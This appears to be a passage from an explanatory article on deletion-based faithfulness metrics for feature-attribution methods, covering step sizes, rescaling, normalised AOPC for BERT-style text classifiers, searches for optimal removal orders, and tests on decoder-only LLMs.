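Their compensation argument also conflicts with an earlier version of the paper, which says SOP does well on deletion because its attention can quickly move from damaged groups to others and update the prediction. Moving attention could change the prediction or preserve it, depending on the other groups' predictions.

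### What the step size adds

DEEL, a research project that publishes software for explaining models, warns in its documentation that the number of removal steps and the maximum share removed can drastically change the score. You et al. repeated their ImageNet test with steps of 256 pixels instead of 10% of the image. A step of 256 pixels is 0.5% of the image, or one patch out of 196, though they give it as about 5%.

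| Method | Steps of 10% | Steps of 0.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.421 | 0.373 | 0.048 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.664 | 0.617 | 0.047 |
| RISE | 0.708 | 0.661 | 0.047 |
| SOP | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.095 |

The scores of 13 of the 15 methods fell by between 0.047 and 0.054, although they originally ranged from 0.210 to 0.708. A program that added up rectangles, multiplying each output by the width of the step that follows it, would produce similar drops. For a curve that falls steadily from 1 to 0, rectangles overstate the area by half the width of a step, which is 0.050 with the large steps and 0.003 with the small ones, a difference of 0.047. The deletion score defined at the start uses straight lines between the points, which avoids most of this error.

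SOP's score fell by twice as much, as it would if its curve collapsed at the first removal. The starting output would then contribute a full rectangle, with an area of 0.100 in one test and 0.005 in the other, and the rest of the curve would contribute 0.009 in both. More than nine tenths of SOP's 0.109 would therefore come from the output before any features were removed.

On this reading, SOP's output averages about 1% of its starting value once each group has lost a single patch. That is hard to believe of a classifier that is right on 73% of images when its groups keep only a fifth of the patches, so the program probably differs from the paper's description.

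DEEL also suggests stopping before all the features are removed, since the order of unimportant features may not matter. But a curve that stops early doesn't include the model's score with everything removed, so the experimenter has to measure that score separately to rescale the curve.

### Rescaling by the start and the floor

To compare curves with different starting outputs and floors, let A be the deletion score, f(0) the starting output and f(L) the floor. Then

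Rescaled score = (A − f(L)) / (f(0) − f(L)).

The result is close to 0 if the output drops to the floor immediately, 0.5 if it falls in a straight line, and close to 1 if it doesn't drop until the end. The next table gives ranked and random-order curves for two invented models. The deletion score is 0.575 for both ranked curves and 0.70 for both random-order ones.

| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
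|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, ranked | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 classes, random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 classes, ranked | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1,000 classes, random | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0 |

The two-class model's score falls three quarters of the way to its floor in the first step, while the thousand-class model keeps most of its output until half the input is removed. Only the measure that uses the floor distinguishes the two models.

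| Measure | 2 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Divided by the starting output | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Random-order score minus deletion score | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Rescaled between start and floor | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Dividing by the starting output corrects for a less confident model but not for the floor or the replacement value. When You and colleagues filled the removed parts of ImageNet photographs with a colour from the image instead of zero, the score of BagNet, a network that adds up predictions from small patches, fell from 0.595 to 0.228, moving it from 13th place to second. They call the results consistent because SOP stayed first.

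Subtracting a ranking's score from the random-order score measures how much the ranking speeds up the fall. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) does the equivalent with AOPC, using the average of 100 random orders as the baseline. This corrects for a model whose score falls quickly whatever the experimenter removes, but the largest possible gain still differs between models. If the curves stay above their floors, the two-class ranking above can beat random order by at most 0.20, and the thousand-class ranking by at most 0.70. A gain of 0.125 is therefore a much better result for the two-class model.

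Rescaling by start and floor corrects both ends of the curve but not its shape between them, so a redundant model still gets a high score even if the ranking is perfect. Rescaling the random-order curves as well helps show this effect. These curves score 0.50 for the two-class model and 0.78 for the thousand-class model, so the thousand-class model is slower to fail under any order. Normalised AOPC goes further by using the best and worst orders for each model. The rescaled score still depends on the replacement value, which is the problem that Picard and colleagues found.

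The formula becomes unstable when the start and floor are close together. If they are 0.55 and 0.50, an error of 0.01 in the area changes the rescaled score by 0.20. It is therefore important to state whether rescaling comes before or after averaging. Suppose one image has a start of 0.9, a floor of 0.1 and an area of 0.30, and another has a start of 0.2, a floor of 0.1 and an area of 0.18. Their rescaled scores are 0.25 and 0.80, which average 0.53. Averaging the curves first and then rescaling gives 0.31, because the image with the higher start counts for more. Rescaling an average curve doesn't change the order of methods tested on one model, but rescaling each image separately can.

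### Variation between images

The survey's standard deviations show that scores also vary widely within a dataset. RISE's mean score on ImageNet is 0.044, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Since scores can't be negative, most images probably score close to zero and a few score much higher. Quartiles or a plot of the distribution would show this better than the mean and standard deviation.

To compare two methods, an experimenter should calculate the difference between their scores on each image. RISE beats LIME by 0.007 on ImageNet. If their scores were uncorrelated across images, the standard error of that difference would be 0.0071, as large as the difference. If the scores had a correlation of 0.67, the standard error would fall to 0.0041, but the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.001 to 0.015. The survey's ImageNet sample is therefore too small to distinguish the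 two methods unless their scores are more strongly correlated than that.

A larger sample makes the average more precise without making a method more reliable on individual images. Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. The confidence intervals around the averages were very narrow. To find out whether different images ranked the methods in the same order, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

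alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. Leaving out the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, reduced it to 0.37, and replacing pixels with random colours instead of the mean reduced it further to 0.13. A method that scores better on average may therefore not score better on a particular image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same check to choose between metrics.

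Much of the variation in scores comes from the images. For most-important-first removal, the average correlation between two methods' scores across images was between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the settings, so an image that scored well under one method tended to score well under the others. Images of frogs generally scored better than images of other classes, so a test set with more frogs would make every method look better.

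Starting confidence can even determine whether a method beats random order. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, SHAP and gradient times input did worse than random on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. Both methods give some pixels negative scores, and removing those should raise the output. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so the output for those images could rise almost no further. Reporting scores separately for low and high starting confidence would reveal such a reversal and make it easier to compare datasets on which the model's confidence differs.

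## Twelve text classifiers and the best score each could get

Normalised AOPC compares each score with the best and worst possible scores for the same model and text, so it corrects for the model's effect on the shape of the curve, which rescaling by start and floor does not. Edin and colleagues tested it on twelve language models, all versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each was trained on one of five datasets: Yelp reviews of businesses, IMDB film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST2), news stories sorted by topic (AG-News), and pairs of sentences that may imply or contradict each other (SNLI). Eight attribution methods ranked the words, and a mask token replaced each removed word.

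### Is 0.25 a good score?

The best possible AOPC varies between models. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa but far below it for the BERT.

These limits also help interpret a flat curve. If the best order lowers the output by only 0.3 on average, no attribution method could have produced a steep curve, so a bad ranking can't be the whole explanation. The limit doesn't identify the cause, which could be that the words are redundant or that the model gives the same label to a text made up entirely of mask tokens.

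Normalised AOPC places the score between the two limits:

Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − worst AOPC) / (best AOPC − worst AOPC)

Suppose the worst scores are 0.05 for the RoBERTa and 0.10 for the BERT. A score of 0.25 then becomes 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 for the RoBERTa and 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.21 for the BERT. The equation in the paper subtracts the best AOPC in the numerator, which would give a perfect ranking a score of 0 and the worst ranking −1. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the worst AOPC.

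### Finding the best and worst orders

For short texts, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing the words. They say this takes N! model runs for N words, which is about 479 million for 12 words. Far fewer runs would be enough, because the model's output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve words have 4,096 possible subsets, so every order could be scored by storing one output for each subset.

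Even that becomes impossible for longer texts, so they used beam search, adapting a method from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). The search builds an order one word at a time and, at each step, keeps only the B partial orders with the largest total drop. A second search keeps those with the smallest total drop to find the worst order.

The beam search takes about B × N² model runs. With BERT and a beam size of 5, a 100-word text took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them.

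To choose B, Edin and colleagues suggest doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000. A typical AG-News story of 37 words takes about 1.4 million runs with a beam of 1,000, while a typical IMDB review of 132 words takes 87,000 with a beam of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG-News affect the prediction only when several are removed together. A narrow beam can discard such a combination before the drop appears. The best score it finds is then too low, which makes the normalised scores of real attributions too high.

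### How normalising changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient to compare the rankings before and after normalising. The coefficient is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Comprehensiveness removes the most important words first, and sufficiency removes the least important first.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
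|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changes the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept the same order. A coefficient of 0.25 means that three of every eight pairs swapped places. AG-News and SNLI had only three models each, so their figures are based on few comparisons.

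Normalising can change the order of methods within one model only because the best and worst possible scores differ from text to text. It gives more weight to texts on which those two scores are close together. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalising is unnecessary when ranking methods on a single model but essential when comparing models. They found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that had compared unnormalised scores across models, and say those findings may need to be re-examined.

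### Why long texts dilute the score

Normalising made a bigger difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a few words of a long text, so most removals have no effect. The table shows how the limits change if one word, or three equally important words, determine the whole output of an additive model.

| Words in the text | Words that matter | Worst AOPC | Best AOPC |
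|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The two models have very different limits with five words, but with 100 words both ranges run from almost 0 to almost 1, so normalising changes little.

Mistakes in the ranking are also harder to detect on long texts. A method that ranked three useless words ahead of the three that matter would still score 0.96 on the 100-word text, or 0.97 after normalising. The mistake would be much clearer if the test stopped after the first ten removals, because the method would then score 0.60 against a best possible 0.90.

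The sufficiency results for the three sentiment datasets fit this explanation. The coefficient for models rises with median text length, from 0.43 on SST2 (19 words) to 0.47 on Yelp (52 words) and 0.72 on IMDB (132 words). Length can't explain everything, since AG-News has the lowest coefficient in the table but longer texts than SST2.

### The gaps that remain

Some models still score much lower than others after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT trained on IMDB but 0.44 for a RoBERTa trained on the same data. All eight methods did worse on the RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, such as that words contribute independently, but they haven't tested this.

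Normalising can't correct for a bad replacement value either, because the limits come from the same altered texts as the score. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, so removing the top-ranked words first did about as much damage as removing them last. Edin and colleagues think that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence may disrupt the model no matter which words are replaced.

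### The best order for a photograph

Searching for the best order also works on images. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 square patches each and searched for the order with the largest area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves. Their method, TRACE, starts with a random order and repeatedly swaps two patches. It keeps every swap that improves the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that make the score worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

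The table compares TRACE with the best of eight existing attribution methods on each network, using black as the replacement value. Wang and Wang report sums over the removal steps, and the areas in the table are those sums divided by 49.

| Network | Best existing method | Its score | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16 | IBA | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| AlexNet | IBA | 0.17 | 0.45 |
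| GoogLeNet | Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| MobileNetV3 | Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| DenseNet-161 | Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.72 |

IBA adds noise inside the network to find which regions it doesn't need. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM reaches only about half the score that the search found possible, a gap that could not have been found by comparing existing methods with each other. TRACE took about 200 seconds per photograph, while a greedy search took 0.7 seconds and reached 85% of TRACE's score.

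Wang and Wang used only 16 patches to check how close the search comes to the best possible order. For each number of removed patches, they found the set that changed the output most, even if it didn't contain the previous set. No order can beat the bound these sets give, and TRACE almost matched it. They have no such check for 49 patches.

They also conclude that with large patches the replacement value hardly matters. On ResNet-18, the eight existing methods rank in the same order whether the replacement is black, the mean colour or blur. But on AlexNet, switching from black to the mean colour moves IBA from first to fifth and RISE from fifth to first.

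### Training a network to maximise the score

Searching separately for each image is slow, so Møller and colleagues trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to predict a good ranking of the pixels while leaving the classifier unchanged. For each training image, they chose a random number k, kept only the k highest-ranked pixels, and adjusted Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for its original answer. Training takes 12 to 16 minutes per classifier, and each explanation then takes about 0.004 seconds.

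They measured the insertion area minus the deletion area on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a network, but to select a set of important pixels instead of ranking them. Ra-NEM has the highest average, 0.494, and comes first on three of the classifiers. It comes only fifth on VGG16, so its score is not an upper limit in the way that an exhaustive search's is. Møller and colleagues attribute such failures to its predicting a ranking without testing it on the image in question. (Their text gives its lead on ConvNeXt as 0.095, but the scores in their table differ by only 0.028.)

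A network trained on the score might learn to exploit particular replacement values. Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt when Møller and colleagues tested it with noise, black and blur, but it had trained with all three. Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment, in which a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses black and blur, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three. At least on ConvNeXt, the ranking therefore doesn't depend on training with the replacement values used in the test.

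### Is an explanation tuned to the score more faithful?

Zhou and Shah argued that if a deletion test measures the quality of an explanation, it seems odd to use any explanation except the one that scores best. They had used beam search on a RoBERTa that classified SST2 sentences, with an objective that combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.218 for random scores. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had also searched for explanations that did well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

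Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search was finding quirks of the test. Their explanations also did well on average on measures the search hadn't optimised, and were competitive in tests where the correct answer was known.

Cai and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from TRACE, arguing that an order which maximises the change in a prediction departs from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect how the model behaves. Wang and Wang's own results give this some support. When they optimised only the most-important-first curve, the resulting order did extremely badly in the reverse test, because the output also fell fast when the patches ranked as unimportant were removed first. They blame off-distribution inputs, since the search may just find the patches whose removal disrupts the network most.

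But an order can fail the reverse test even if no input is unfamiliar. The best deletion order for the AND model above starts with one feature from each pair. Reversing that order removes the other two features first, which breaks both pairs just as quickly. A ranking that is excellent for deletion can therefore be poor for sufficiency because the features interact.

Wang and Wang got better results when they optimised both curves together, and one example suggests that the resulting ranking can reflect what a network relies on. They trained a network on pictures in which waterbirds almost always appeared over water and landbirds over land. For a test picture of a waterbird, TRACE ranked the coastline highest for this network, but the bird's wings highest for a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

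A tuned order correctly shows which removals change the output most. To be a faithful explanation in a broader sense, it should also pass tests that weren't used to tune it. The orders that Zhou and Shah found meet this standard better than an order tuned to deletion alone.

Tuning the model is a greater danger. It is a clear case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a program that detects incomplete texts and changes the classifier's output for them. This raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations on film reviews from 0.01 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's predictions on intact texts.

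### Language models that generate text

The models in these text experiments are small by current standards, and most only classify text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attributions for Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which generate text one token at a time. They began with an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved.

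That test favours methods that give high scores to everything. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three common gradient-based methods kept about 18 to 21. The random scores did better than all six established methods in the comparison, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, the best of the six.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. On average, the first would keep 36% of the words and the second 50%. The square roots of the first method's scores equal the second's scores, so after this correction the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test with shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

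When the amount of text was controlled, random scores came last or second to last at preserving the output. But on SST2 with Llama, most methods did better than random only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the most important words incorrectly.

The paper's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models when the test removed high-scoring words instead of keeping them. On one model, that result depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions where scores are several times higher than on the other datasets. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth of nine. On the other model, it beat the runner-up by only 0.520 to 0.517.

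Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test on the three classification datasets, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted label changed. A larger area under the curve is better here.

| Ranking | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.271 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 |
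| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 |

Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. The best ranking for each model beats random order by only about 0.06. Huang and Chan don't estimate the best possible score, so we can't tell whether that is a poor result. Estimating that score with beam search would be slow for models of this size. Edin and colleagues say that the computation beam search needs grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a 100-word text that takes a minute with BERT's 110 million parameters would take more than an hour with 8 billion.
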